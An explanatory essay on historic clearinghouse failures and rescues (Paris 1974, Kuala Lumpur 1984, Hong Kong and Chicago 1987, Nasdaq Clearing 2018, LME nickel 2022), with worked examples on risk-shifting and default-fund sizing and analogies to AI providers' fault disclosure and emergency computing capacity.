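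Under the final agreement, the sellers received 6,017 francs a ton and CLAM gave up all its assets. Its large shareholders sold their shares for one franc each. The associations of sugar and beet producers added 15 million francs, presumably because they needed a futures market most. The government paid nothing directly. The market reopened in January 1976, almost 14 months after it closed, with a new clearinghouse.

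### Why a clearinghouse with little capital waits

Economists call CLAM's behavior risk-shifting. A company's owners can lose no more than the company is worth, so when it is close to failure they gain from a gamble whose worst outcomes fall on someone else.

Suppose a clearinghouse has capital of 10 and no default fund, and a failed member's position would cost it 6 to close today. If it waits, the price is equally likely to recover, which would erase the loss, or to fall further, which would increase the loss to 30.

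| Choice | Owners lose | Members lose | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the position now | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Wait, and the price recovers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, and the price falls | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Average result of waiting | 5 | 10 | 15 |

Waiting more than doubles the average loss, but it saves the owners 1 on average, so they wait. If the clearinghouse had capital of 30 or more, its owners would bear the whole loss. Waiting would then cost them 15 on average, so they would close the position.

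More generally, let *L* be the cost of closing now, *E* the owners' capital and *p* the chance of a recovery. If a further fall would wipe the owners out, waiting pays for them when (1 − *p*) × *E* is less than *L*, or

*p* > 1 − *L*/*E*.

In the example, the owners wait whenever the chance of recovery is above 40 percent. With capital of 30, they would wait only if it were above 80 percent.

The same formula can be used to check the Paris story. Varsano's first offer would have cost CLAM 8.1 million francs out of 31.8 million. Because losing in court meant losing everything, refusing the offer made sense for the shareholders only if they thought Article 22 had at least about a 75 percent chance of surviving. The December ruling may have encouraged them, but the Council of State had struck down a similar decision for grain futures in the 1930s, and people in the trade knew this. Limited liability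 may therefore not fully explain the refusal.

Bignon and Vuillemey also blame CLAM's governance. Its president was a former broker whose firm still held a small bet on higher prices, and they describe the management as dominated by brokers on that side of the market. But CLAM's statutes gave brokers only four of the 12 board seats, the commodity trades five and banks three, so brokers may have relied more on influence than on votes.

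In 2017 Bignon and Vuillemey attributed the Paris failure to inexperienced investors, the unchecked growth of one position and risk-shifting. When they published the study in the *Review of Finance*, they called conflicts of interest the main cause (Bignon and Vuillemey 2020). Yet Vuillemey had told advisers to the French market regulator, the AMF, that the high share of private investors was a main reason for the failure (AMF 2017). Evidence from London and New York supports this view, since sugar prices moved in much the same way there, but large financial institutions did much of the trading and no clearinghouse failed.

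The archives also contain evidence that CLAM's owners did not want recklessness during the boom, before losses were near and the temptation to gamble arose. When CLAM raised margins in 1974, its shares rose an average of 2.3 percent more than the market would predict over the next five days, even though higher margins discourage trading and so reduce fees. Shareholders seem to have understood that CLAM could fail and welcomed stricter rules.

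A default fund can weaken that temptation, depending on the order in which owners and members pay. Suppose the owners in the example pay the first 2 of any loss, the members pay the next 20 and the owners pay the last 8. Closing now costs the owners 2, while waiting costs them 5 on average, so they close. If the members instead paid everything above the first 2, waiting would cost the owners only 1 on average, and they would wait again. Bignon and Vuillemey therefore favor splitting the clearinghouse's capital into layers, with members' money between them. They acknowledge that members who share the losses have less protection against one another's failure.

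The Reserve Bank of Australia points out that the risk-shifting model omits the damage to decision-makers' reputations. The Bank thinks later reforms have largely dealt with the problem, since clearinghouses must now hold a minimum amount of capital and contribute to their own default funds, and independent supervisors would probably notice a long delay. In Paris, a minister had the power to close the market and may not have known the rulebook well.

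### Kuala Lumpur, March 1984

According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, the Kuala Lumpur failure began in early 1984, when a trader named Loo Cheng Ghee sold large amounts of palm oil futures through a single broker. On February 22 the clearinghouse asked that broker to restrict its trading, and Loo spread his business over five others. By March many of his contracts were about to fall due. He had no palm oil to deliver, so he had to buy contracts back, which pushed the price up further against him. The exchange limited trading on March 12. Over the next two days all six brokers defaulted.

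Some traders had warned of manipulation weeks earlier. The exchange and its clearinghouse did not act more decisively, reportedly in part because board members held palm oil positions of their own and felt unable to intervene. The official regulator had no real powers, and the members had no shared default fund. When trading resumed after a week, the price had fallen by more than half, and a year later trading volume was down more than 95 percent.

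Sources disagree about the year. The account that Kiff reprints puts the failure in 1983, as do Bignon and Vuillemey in passing. A speech from the time, Lim (1984), *UMNO Youth action tantamount to declaration of no confidence*, supports 1984. Lim told Malaysia's parliament on March 27 that a minister had set up a tribunal on the affair the week before. He led the opposition, so he is a poor judge of who was to blame, but his speech is good evidence for the date. The account in Kiff also says that a fall in prices caused the defaults. The Australian sequence is more plausible, because a trader who has sold loses money when the price rises.

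### London, March 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) is the world's main market for industrial metals, and its sister company LME Clear is the clearinghouse. On March 7, 2022, the price of nickel for delivery in three months rose by 69 percent. Early the next morning it more than doubled, passing $100,000 a ton. The LME suspended trading at 8:15 and announced at 12:15 that it would cancel the morning's trades, according to *The English Court of Appeal upholds dismissal of LME nickel crisis claims*, by the law firm Freshfields. The nickel market stayed shut for eight days.

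Anyone who had sold nickel owed variation margin as the price rose. At $100,000 a ton, some members would probably have been unable to pay. LME Clear would then have had to buy nickel to replace their contracts, which would have raised the price and the next round of margin. Metalnomist's *Elliott Management Loses Appeal in LME Nickel Trades Dispute* (2024) reported that the judge in the later appeal called this a "death spiral" and said it left the LME with "effectively no choice". Cancelling the trades took the market back to the previous evening's price, which spared the sellers the loss and erased the buyers' profit.

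Two buyers sued. The hedge fund Elliott said the decision had cost it $456 million, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Court of Appeal finds for London Metal Exchange*, and accused the exchange of bailing out the other side. The trading firm Jane Street claimed $15 million. It argued that traders should be able to rely on trades made in good faith and that an exchange should cancel them only after rigorous analysis, according to Tobin and Desai (2023) in *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*.

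The High Court rejected both claims in November 2023. The Court of Appeal rejected Elliott's appeal on October 7, 2024, and held that the law required the LME to have a power to cancel trades after extreme price movements, according to City AM's *Elliott’s appeal over London Metal Exchange nickel shutdown dismissed* (2024). The judges accepted that Elliott's cancelled trades were property under human-rights law, but, as Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide* explains, that property was subject from the start to the LME's power to cancel.

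The outcomes in Paris and London differed in large part because of the rulebooks. The LME used a power written for extreme price movements, while CLAM stretched a rule about war and *force majeure* to cover a fall in the price of sugar. The LME also decided within four hours, whereas CLAM spent half a year defending a price that no one would pay.

The LME fared worse with its regulator than in the courts. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined it £9,245,900, after a 30 percent discount for early settlement, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025). This was the FCA's first fine on an investment exchange. The LME used price bands, which block orders too far from the recent price. In the early hours of March 8, only fairly junior staff were on duty. They did not alert senior managers and switched the bands off, according to the trade publication FOW (2025). The FCA concluded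 that this let the price rise much faster than it otherwise could have.

The LME accepted the findings on its controls. But, as Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025) notes, it pointed out that the FCA had not found that the bands could have prevented the disorder. The LME has since limited daily price moves to 15 percent. Such limits slow a panic but can trap traders who want to get out, as Nataf's clients found in 1974.

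The fine was worth about $12 million, less than 3 percent of what Elliott alone said it had lost. British law protects the exchange from damages claims over its regulatory decisions, except human-rights claims, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal rejects $12 billion challenge to London Metal Exchange* (2024). Parliament may have good reasons for this protection, since an exchange that feared lawsuits might hesitate in a crisis. But it means the LME's direct cost bore little relation to the losses it moved from one side to the other.

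### When an AI provider admits a fault

An AI provider may learn before its customers do that its model has been giving wrong answers. It then decides when to tell them, a choice like CLAM's in the last week of November 1974. Some faults are silent, meaning the answers look normal and customers have no reason to check.

Suppose that admitting a fault at once would cost the provider 6 in refunds and lost business. If it stays silent, it loses 30 if someone finds out and nothing otherwise. Silence then has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of discovery is below 20 percent.

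The provider's loss is limited differently here than in the Paris example. CLAM guaranteed every trade, so it bore losses until its capital was gone. The leading AI companies are worth far more than an ordinary fault could cost them, but customers bear their own losses unless a contract or a court shifts them to the provider, and contracts commonly cap what the provider must pay. If customers lost 150 from the fault and the provider had to bear all of it, staying silent would be profitable only when the chance of discovery was below 4 percent.

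CLAM could not influence the world price of sugar and could only hope that it would recover, whereas a model provider can repair its model without telling anyone. A quiet repair does not help a company that has already acted on the earlier answers, because the company does not know that it should go back and check them.

Legal duties to disclose weaken the case for silence but leave gaps. The EU AI Act, for instance, requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the authorities, meaning grave harm such as deaths or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A fault that makes a million answers slightly worse may not qualify, and a report to an authority does not necessarily reach customers.

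Concern for reputation can lead a provider to admit a fault or to hide it. A provider depends on future subscriptions, much as a clearinghouse depends on future fees, and customers may forgive a fault more easily than a cover-up. But the same concern discourages early admission, particularly if rivals have similar faults and say nothing. Reputational pressure also works only when people find out about the fault. CLAM's share price collapsed when CLAM declared the default and the market closed, not when sugar began to fall, so a week's delay also postponed the fall in its shares.

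Delays can also happen without a gamble. At the LME, junior staff saw the problem first but did not pass it on, and an AI provider could just as easily leave a customer's complaint in a support queue.

The clearing cases suggest deciding in advance when a provider must disclose a problem. Historians can say that CLAM was late because a missed margin payment has an exact date. A decline in a model's accuracy usually doesn't, and the provider usually runs the tests and holds the records. A contract could create a clear date by requiring the provider to warn customers within a day once the error rate in an agreed test passes a set level. This would help little unless the customer or an outside auditor could also see the test results.

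## Hong Kong and Chicago in October 1987: public rescue and emergency cash

On Monday, October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6 percent, its largest one-day fall ever. Within a day, Hong Kong's clearing guarantor faced losses many times larger than its capital. Chicago's clearinghouses were solvent, but payments of record size were arriving late. The authorities saved both markets by lending to the Hong Kong guarantor, which could not repay from its own funds, and by persuading banks in Chicago to keep lending.

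### Three companies behind one guarantee

In May 1986, the Hong Kong Futures Exchange began trading contracts on the Hang Seng Index, the main measure of local share prices. Monthly volume grew from 31,000 contracts to 601,000 by September 1987. The exchange ran the trading, and a separate company, ICCH (Hong Kong), cleared the trades and set the margin. A third company, the Futures Guarantee Corporation, guaranteed the contracts. It had HK$15 million of capital and about HK$7.5 million of reserves, together worth less than US$3 million.

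The company that set the margin therefore did not bear the losses if the margin was too low. ICCH was one of the guarantor's seven shareholders, but it could lose only its stake in a very small company. The market had no default fund. According to *Moving the Goalposts* (1990), which drew on interviews with people in the market, the guarantor believed that its duty was limited to its own net assets. The official inquiry, the Davison Report of 1988, concluded that the three-way structure confused responsibilities and prevented adequate risk management. The inquiry led to the creation of Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission.

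Positions were also concentrated. The trader Robert Ng and a few associates held more than half of all the bets on a rising index, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia. Many of the other buyers were small speculators who had borrowed their margin from their brokers, so a client's default would leave the broker with both the unpaid loan and the client's trading losses.

Buyers had deposited initial margin of about 8 percent of a contract's value, and on October 19 the index fell by about 11 percent, so their losses exceeded their deposits. At midday ICCH demanded another HK$8,000 per contract from the 49 members with net bets on a rise, and it collected all but HK$7 million of the HK$192 million due. Then New York crashed overnight. By the end of Tuesday, brokers had not paid HK$108 million, or 28 percent, of the HK$382 million they owed on Monday's prices. The shortfall was almost five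 times the guarantor's entire resources. It was also an underestimate, because the daily price limit had kept the futures from falling further.

### Why cancelling the contracts would have deepened the crash

Early on Tuesday the stock exchange's committee suspended trading for the remaining four days of the week because it feared panic selling and had a backlog of more than 250,000 unsettled deals. The futures exchange closed its index market for the same period. *Moving the Goalposts* argues that the closure only postponed the problem, and it accuses the main decision-makers of a conflict of interest. But the closure gave the government five days to arrange a rescue that it had not planned.

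On Wednesday the chairman of the futures exchange pressed for a quicker solution: canceling all the roughly 40,000 open contracts at Monday's closing price, which traders call ringing out. The buyers would have escaped any further loss, and the guarantor would have had little left to guarantee. CLAM had wanted much the same in Paris. The Hong Kong government refused, largely because of how the sellers would have responded.

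Most of the sellers were arbitrageurs, traders who profit from small differences between two prices. The futures had been trading well above the index, so these traders bought the shares in the index and sold futures against them. For example, a trader who bought shares with the index at 3,800 and sold futures at 3,900 would earn 100 whatever happened to share prices, because a future settles at the level of the index when it expires. The table compares the outcomes if the index drops to 2,242, where it closed on the day trading resumed.

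| | Contract stays in force | Contract cancelled at 3,519, Monday's close |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on the futures | 1,658 | 381 |
| Loss on the shares | 1,558 | 1,558 |
| Result | +100 | −1,177 |

Cancelling the futures contracts would have left the arbitrageurs holding shares with no protection against a further fall, so they would have tried to sell as soon as the stock market opened. The futures brokers estimated these holdings at HK$5 billion to HK$6 billion, more than the HK$4.2 billion that the whole stock market had traded on October 19. The brokers had a reason to exaggerate because they wanted public money, but even a sale half that size would have hurt many shareholders who had never traded a future.

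### The HK$2 billion loan

That same Wednesday the brokers proposed putting HK$2 billion of new capital into the guarantor, half of it from the government, enough to cover a fall of 1,000 points in the index. The government replied that the guarantor's shareholders should supply the capital themselves. It hired the London bank Hambros as its adviser, and over the weekend it accepted the same division of the cost, but for a loan at market interest rates instead of new capital:

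| Lender | Amount (HK$ billion) |
|---|---|
| The government's Exchange Fund | 1.0 |
| The guarantor's seven shareholders | 0.5 |
| Brokers and members of the futures exchange | 0.5 |

The government would put its money in last and be repaid first. Repayment would come from whatever the defaulting members eventually paid and from levies on later trades in both shares and futures, so people who traded only shares would bear part of the cost. The arbitrageurs promised to keep the shares that matched their futures until they closed those contracts or the contracts expired, and they did.

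When the markets reopened on October 26, the index fell by 1,120 points, or 33 percent, and the futures by 44 percent. The first HK$2 billion was supposed to cover a fall of only 1,000 points. That afternoon the guarantor's chairman warned that the guarantor would have to stop guaranteeing trades. By evening the government and three banks had promised another HK$2 billion, which would have been enough even if the index had fallen to 1,000. The guarantor never drew on this second sum.

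The fall put 45 brokers in default. Some of them paid late, and the exchange liquidated the positions of the other 34 between October 27 and November 2. The guarantor drew HK$1.795 billion of the first loan, about 80 times its own resources. A British minister told Parliament that the Hong Kong government considered its use of public money fully justified (Hansard, 1987). The lenders were still collecting repayments three years later.

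The market survived, but volume dropped to between 30,000 and 40,000 contracts a month, and most of the business did not return soon. The Davison Report recommended putting the clearinghouse inside the exchange and backing its guarantee with a fund from the clearing members. It also recommended that representatives of those backing the risk sit on the clearinghouse's board, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Hong Kong stock market and exchange rate* (1988). That would have given those who covered the losses a say in setting the margin.

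### Late payments in Chicago

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) listed futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. These futures fell 29 percent on October 19, and margin calls rose to about ten times their usual size. The buyers owed the sellers about $2.5 billion. Under the CME's rules, the buyers had to pay before trading opened the next morning, and the clearinghouse paid the sellers only after it had collected. A trader who had lost on one contract and gained as much on another still had to find cash for the loss before receiving the gain.

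A Federal Reserve diagram shows how margin money moved. The clearinghouse asked its member for payment, the member asked its customer, and the customer asked a bank. The money then came back through the member, the member's bank and the clearinghouse's bank. On an ordinary day, several of these parties paid before they had received anything themselves and recovered the money a few hours later. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) describes how, in Chicago, four banks made such advances to the clearing members, many of which belonged to Wall Street firms and repaid with money borrowed in New York.

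By Tuesday morning the advances exceeded the Chicago banks' lending limits. The securities firms Goldman Sachs and Kidder Peabody had together advanced $1.5 billion that they had not yet recovered, according to *Central Clearing and Liquidity*, a speech by Federal Reserve governor Powell (2017). Some firms stopped advancing money, so each payment had to wait for the previous one. If five payments take half an hour each, they can all finish in half an hour with credit but need two and a half hours without it. Customers who could not pay in time had to sell, which pushed prices down and made the next margin calls larger.

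From about 10:00 to 12:30 Chicago time, computer faults disrupted transfers between New York and Chicago on Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's payment system. Two CME members had still not received their money by noon, when the clearinghouse had usually paid everyone. This started a false rumor that the CME was insolvent, which scared some traders away. The Options Clearing Corporation, which cleared share options, finished its morning settlement two and a half hours late.

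The options exchange also suspended trading in many index products at 11:45 New York time and the CME halted at 12:15. Both resumed shortly after 1:00. Carlson attributes the halts to gaps in trading on the New York Stock Exchange and to fears that it would close, so the late payments were only part of the disorder that day. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), the official American inquiry, found that no clearinghouse or major investment bank defaulted. But the possibility of a default led some dealers to trade less and made investors more uncertain, so a clearinghouse can damage a market by paying late even if it is solvent.

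### What the banks and the Federal Reserve did

The CME needed a loan from Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank, to open that Tuesday. VoxEU's *Black Monday thirty years after*, by the economists Cecchetti and Schoenholtz, puts the loan at $100 million, while an account reprinted by Kiff puts it at $400 million, advanced minutes before the opening bell. Even the larger amount was only 16 percent of the money due, and one bank could cover it.

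The American government had rescued that bank, Continental, in 1984, and a federal agency still owned 60 percent of its shares. Continental also put several hundred million dollars into its own affiliate First Options, the largest options-clearing firm, against the wishes of its federal supervisor. Nygaard (2020), in *Federal Reserve's Response to the 1987 Market Crash*, reports that the Federal Reserve intervened to allow the payment. Continental later reported losses of more than $100 million, so Chicago's problems were not only about the timing of payments. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz say that a good deal of luck contributed to the outcome.

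Before trading began on Tuesday, the Federal Reserve announced in one sentence that it was ready to supply cash to the financial system. It then bought government securities earlier in the day than usual, which put cash into the banks and lowered the overnight interest rate from over 7.5 percent to about 7 percent. Gerald Corrigan, the president of its New York branch, called the heads of large banks. After his call, Citicorp's lending to securities firms reached $1.4 billion, compared with the usual $200 million to $400 million.

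The Federal Reserve's direct loans to banks rose only modestly that week. Commercial banks did most of the emergency lending, and they were willing to partly because they knew they could get cash themselves. Later writers mostly agree that this worked. Bernanke (1990), in *Clearing and Settlement during the Crash*, compared clearinghouses with banks and insurers and judged the Federal Reserve's role vital. Carlson and Powell both worked for the Federal Reserve, but Bernanke wrote as an academic, and the presidential inquiry reached a similar view.

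### Insolvency and a shortage of cash

A firm is insolvent if it owes more than it owns, while a firm that is short of cash owns enough but cannot turn it into money before a payment is due. Suppose two clearinghouses must each pay 80 today, both keep their reserves in bonds, and bonds sell for only 70 percent of their normal value in the panic.

| | Short of cash | Insolvent |
|---|---|---|
| Normal value of its bonds | 100 | 20 |
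| Payments due today | 80 | 80 |
| Cash from selling the bonds in the panic | 70 | 14 |
| What is left if it borrows 80 and repays after the panic | 20 | −60 |

The clearinghouse that is short of cash fails if it has to sell its bonds, and a loan saves it at no cost to the lender. A loan to the insolvent one only delays the loss, because someone must eventually lose 60. If the panic lasts and bond prices never recover, the clearinghouse that was short of cash becomes insolvent too.

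A lender of last resort lends to solvent firms when no one else will. Central banks usually do this job because they can create money. The classic rule, from the nineteenth-century journalist Walter Bagehot, is to lend freely against good collateral at a high rate of interest. Money and Banking's *Ten Years After Bear*, discussing the crisis of 2007 to 2009, treats rebuilding firms' capital as far beyond this role. Chicago mostly needed a lender of last resort. Hong Kong's rescue took the form of a loan, but the guarantor had almost nothing to repay it with, so levies on later trading in effect supplied new capital.

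Cecchetti and Schoenholtz doubt that an American clearinghouse would often run short of cash while still solvent and holding plenty of good collateral. The Federal Reserve cannot lend to an insolvent clearinghouse, so they want a plan for the government to take one over. Powell put more weight on shortages of cash. After Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, the five largest clearinghouses called for $27 billion of extra margin in two days, about five times the average. Members usually had an hour to meet calls made during the day. All of them paid, although the amounts surprised many.

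Powell therefore wanted clearinghouses to arrange their credit in advance. A lender that has signed a commitment must plan for it, and supervisors can check whether several clearinghouses are relying on the same money. The commitment has a yearly cost, which members end up paying. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010, allows emergency central-bank credit for the most important clearinghouses, but Bernanke (2011), in *Clearinghouses, Financial Stability, and Financial Reform*, warned that this could make them careless about arranging their own credit.

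Before the Federal Reserve existed, banks supported one another in emergencies. The New York Clearing House, which settled checks between the city's banks, issued loan certificates to members that were short of cash, in exchange for a pledge of assets. Other members accepted the certificates in place of money. The New Bagehot Project's *Broad-Based Emergency Liquidity* reports that only a few banks failed in the panic of 1890, though the Treasury also supplied a lot of cash and two groups of banks rescued others. Clearinghouses used certificates again in the panic of 1907. They helped but did not end the demand for public action, and Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913.

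### Who would lend computing power?

For an AI provider, the scarce resource in an emergency is computing capacity, because every answer takes time on specialized chips. A provider with a sound model may have too few chips if a data center fails or demand suddenly jumps. This resembles Chicago's problem, and borrowed machines could solve it. Extra machines are useless if the model itself gives wrong answers or a government has ordered the provider to withdraw it. The provider is then closer to Hong Kong's guarantor, because it lacks what its customers paid for.

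A central bank can create as much money as it needs in an afternoon, but no one can make chips that quickly. A lender of computing power would have to keep machines idle or take them from work that can wait. The best candidate is training new models. Training runs save their progress at intervals, so a provider can stop one and resume it later with some delay. It could then use those machines to answer customers, if its engineers had prepared and tested the switch beforehand.

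Any bank's money can pay any bill, but a model provider can use another company's machines only after copying its model onto them. Because the model is among its most valuable secrets, the provider would want to agree on security long before an emergency. Without that agreement, its customers would have to move to a rival's model, and the rival would need the spare machines.

Powell's advice on credit fits this problem fairly well. A provider could pay a yearly fee for the right to use a set number of machines within an hour of asking, and the owner would have to show in regular tests that it could free them. Lenders from outside the industry would be safest. The Options Clearing Corporation, for example, arranged emergency funding from a pension fund, which was less likely than a clearing member to need cash on the same day. An AI provider might borrow machines from a research laboratory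 whose calculations can wait, since a cloud company that already hosts several providers could get requests from all of them at once.

Providers could also copy the New York banks and pool part of their capacity, with each borrower repaying in machine time. The pool would work when one provider lost a data center, but it would fall short, as the certificates did in 1907, if demand had grown so fast that no member had capacity to spare.

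Someone would also have to decide who gets the borrowed machines first. Corrigan's calls worked because the banks depended on the Federal Reserve and knew it could supply them with cash. An official who called the AI companies today would have no chips to offer. Hong Kong's government could negotiate over a weekend because the exchanges were shut, but a hospital that uses a model to sort urgent cases cannot close for four days.

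Existing arrangements cover only parts of this. Rival AI firms rent computing power to one another, and cloud companies sell reserved capacity, but a provider that fills its reserved machines with everyday work has none left for an emergency. The US National AI Research Resource pilot and the European Union's AI Factories give researchers and smaller companies time on large computers. Both select users through applications, which is too slow for an outage. Neither program is responsible for rescuing a commercial provider, and no public body appears to be. Some companies may have private contracts for emergency capacity, but they seldom publish the terms, so customers cannot tell whether two providers are counting on the same machines.

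## Nasdaq Clearing 2018 and the size of a default fund

Default funds like those the Hong Kong inquiry recommended later became standard. In September 2018 Nasdaq Clearing, a clearinghouse in Stockholm, used almost two-thirds of its default fund because a single private trader could not pay. The fund covered the loss, and taxpayers lost nothing. But the trader's portfolio accounted for less than 5 percent of the margin in that market, and the other members wanted to know how he could cost them so much.

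### One trader's bet on electricity prices

Nasdaq Clearing belongs to the American exchange group Nasdaq. Its commodities service clears contracts on Nordic and German electricity and had 166 members, all of them companies or public bodies except Einar Aas, a Norwegian power trader. Aas had traded power for more than a decade and paid more tax in 2016 than anyone else in Norway, according to *Deconstructing a Default* (2018), an article from the futures industry's trade association, FIA. He cleared his own trades, so no bank stood between him and the clearinghouse.

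Aas had bet that the spread, or gap, between Nordic and German electricity prices would narrow. It was usually steady. Nasdaq's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018) reports that since 2011, 99 percent of daily changes in the spread had been below €1 and the largest had been €1.60. In the first week of September the spread widened every day, by between €0.33 and €0.93, and Aas met all his margin calls.

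On Monday, September 10, weather forecasts and a change in German policy on carbon emissions pushed the two prices apart. The spread widened by €5.56, 17 times a normal day's change. The clearinghouse called for more margin that day, and Aas did not pay in full.

Nasdaq Clearing declared Aas in default at 8:20 on Tuesday morning. Selling his contracts on the open market could have moved prices further against the clearinghouse, so its default committee chose a closed auction. Six members had standing agreements to help close out a failed member's positions, and the committee invited four members to bid. Nasdaq announced late on Wednesday evening that it had closed out the portfolio. The loss beyond Aas's collateral was €114 million.

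| Money, in order of use | Available (€ million) | Used (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Aas's own collateral | Not disclosed | All |
| Nasdaq's first layer of capital | 7 | 7 |
| Other members' default fund | 166 | 107 |
| Nasdaq's second layer of capital | 19 | 0 |

On Thursday Nasdaq told the members to refill the fund within two business days (Reuters, *Nasdaq says clearing members must pay $117 million after power trader's default*, 2018). Each owed about 68 percent of its previous contribution. The Finnish energy company Fortum owed about €20 million and Norway's Statkraft €5 million, according to SweetCrudeReports' *Energy firms, Nasdaq to prop up power market after trader default* (2018). On Friday Nasdaq raised margins and committed another 200 million Swedish kronor (SEK), about €19 million, of its own money for 90 days to absorb losses before the members' fund. All the members had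 paid by Monday, September 17, and the market stayed open throughout. In December Nasdaq kept the extra capital in place until further notice (Nasdaq, 2018).

Aas agreed to liquidate his estate, and the clearinghouse's rules gave the members first claim on the proceeds, according to Nasdaq's *Update on Commodities Member Default* (2018) and its earlier notice. The members ultimately lost between SEK 250 million and SEK 350 million, or roughly €24 million to €33 million at the exchange rate of the time. Nasdaq had paid them about €20 million, and most of the remaining recovery presumably came from Aas. The members eventually recovered most of the €107 million, but they had to provide the full amount in cash within two business days.

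### Most of the loss came from selling the position

Nasdaq called the price move a "Black Swan", an event too rare to plan for. The published margin rules suggest that this is only part of the explanation. For each of the two electricity markets, Nasdaq required a deposit large enough to cover 99.2 percent of past two-day price moves, plus a 25 percent buffer. It then gave Aas a 50 percent discount because the two prices normally moved together, according to BIS's *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018). The remaining margin would cover a change of about €4 in the spread between the two prices, two and a half times the largest daily change in seven years, so the deposit did not look careless on price moves alone.

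Nasdaq charged Aas nothing extra for the size of his position. The position was a large part of a Nordic power market that had been shrinking for a decade, and a buyer who takes on such a position wants a big discount.

A rough calculation suggests that at least €85 million of the €114 million arose while Nasdaq was disposing of the position, through further price moves and the discount that the winning bidder obtained. Clarus' *Default at Nasdaq Clearing* reports that the commodities service held about €1.5 billion of initial margin in March 2018, so Aas's share of less than 5 percent was at most €75 million. If that covered a change of €4, a change of €5.56 would have cost him about €104 million, or €29 million more than his margin. *A tale of two CCPs*, in the trade publication Risk.net, found a similar amount in Nasdaq's later disclosures, a margin shortfall of €23 million that was probably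 Aas's. The calculation uses margin data from six months before the default, but the gap between €29 million and €114 million is too wide for that to explain.

The head of ICE Clear U.S., a rival American clearinghouse, said her firm would have charged extra for a position of that size and that the charge would have covered the loss. The arithmetic and the BIS comparison with Lehman Brothers both support her claim, although she was speaking in hindsight about a competitor. Lehman had $9 trillion of interest-rate swaps at one London clearinghouse when it failed, and closing them out used only about a third of its margin because the positions were fairly balanced and the market for them was even larger.

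Several people in the industry also blamed the auction, arguing that more bidders would have brought a better price. ICE lets non-members bid, and it can use the default-fund contributions of members who refuse to bid before those of other members. But every invited firm learns what the clearinghouse has to sell and could trade against it. There may also have been few firms able to take on the whole position. Travis Nesmith of the Federal Reserve concluded that a clearinghouse should consider the number of possible buyers from the start, when it sets its margins and limits.

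### What the Swedish regulator found

Finansinspektionen, the Swedish financial regulator, concluded in its decision on the case, *Warning and administrative fine* (2021), that the most basic fault was in the membership rules. Nasdaq Clearing set a minimum amount of capital for each category of member, regardless of how much the member traded, and did not limit the size of positions in any category. A member could therefore meet the capital requirement and then build a position many times too large for that amount of capital. Norway's regulator had limited positions in these contracts, but Aas had not exceeded those limits.

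The other requirements were too vague to apply. A member needed a "suitable" organization and "sufficient" competence, but no document defined either word. The clearinghouse checked its members' finances once a year from their published accounts and did not begin annual reviews of their operations until late 2018. Its rules did not say openly that a private person could join.

Nasdaq Clearing replied that watching whether members paid their daily margin calls was the best way to spot trouble. But Aas had paid every call in the week before the default. Nasdaq Clearing also argued that the regulator, Finansinspektionen, had approved its membership rules in earlier annual reviews. Finansinspektionen answered that those reviews had been too limited in scope to prevent it from acting later. That may be legally correct, but years of supervision had still not stopped the clearinghouse from admitting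 members without exposure limits.

The second finding concerned the auction. Nasdaq Clearing had auctioned new contracts that roughly mirrored Aas's instead of selling his, and it kept both sets until June 2019. Gains on one set were supposed to offset losses on the other, but their terms and payment timing did not match exactly, so the clearinghouse ran a risk that European law allows only briefly. It told the regulator that the hedge was perfect and that it had been waiting for a better moment to transfer the contracts. Finansinspektionen rejected both arguments and noted that the clearinghouse's own plans allowed two to four days to close out most such positions. It also found that the September 2018 press releases had misled members by saying that the clearinghouse had closed out the portfolio when it had only hedged it.

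The third finding was about an error in the margin software. In 2015 electricity certificates, which producers of renewable power can sell, switched from euros to kronor. Nasdaq Clearing's staff did not add the currency conversion to the program that calculated margin, so it offset amounts in kronor against amounts in euros. Two specialists were supposed to check each other's work, but the company had no written record of the procedure. The error went unnoticed for three years. On November 26, 2018, it made margins about €50 million too low, including about €42 million for one member. Some foreign news reports linked the error to the Aas loss. Finansinspektionen (2021) corrected them three days after the decision, saying that it had not examined or established a link.

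The regulator considered the breaches serious enough to justify closing the business. It issued a warning instead, because Nasdaq Clearing had begun to fix the problems, and fined the clearinghouse SEK 300 million, more than half of its 2019 turnover. Kammarrätten i Stockholm, the administrative court of appeal, found the fine disproportionate and cut it to SEK 250 million in November 2022. The reduced fine became final in October 2023, when the highest administrative court declined to hear the case (Finansinspektionen, *Nasdaq Clearing Aktiebolag receives a warning and an administrative fine*). By then Nasdaq Clearing had barred private individuals, raised some capital requirements and introduced exposure limits.

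### How to calculate the size of a fund

To apply Cover-2, a clearinghouse starts with a list of market scenarios, some taken from past crises and some invented. European rules require them to be "extreme but plausible". For each scenario the clearinghouse works out what every member would lose and subtracts the member's margin. The result is the member's shortfall, or zero if the margin is enough:

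shortfall = max(stress loss − margin, 0).

The clearinghouse adds the two largest shortfalls in each scenario and must hold the largest of these sums in advance.

In this example with five members, prices jump in one scenario and collapse in the other. "Gain" means the member makes money.

| Member | Margin | Loss if prices jump | Shortfall | Loss if prices collapse | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
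| A | 100 | 160 | 60 | Gain | 0 |
| B | 80 | Gain | 0 | 130 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 85 | 25 | 70 | 10 |
| D | 40 | Gain | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| E | 20 | 35 | 15 | Gain | 0 |
| Two largest shortfalls | | | 85 | | 90 |

The fund must be 90. Member A has the largest single shortfall, but the collapse scenario determines the fund's size because B and D are both badly exposed to it. Clearinghouses usually divide the fund among members in proportion to their margin, so A pays 30, B 24, C 18, D 12 and E 6.

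If prices collapse and B and D fail, the clearinghouse first uses the 36 they contributed and then takes the other 54 from A, C and E, which empties the fund. If C fails too, the clearinghouse is short by 10.

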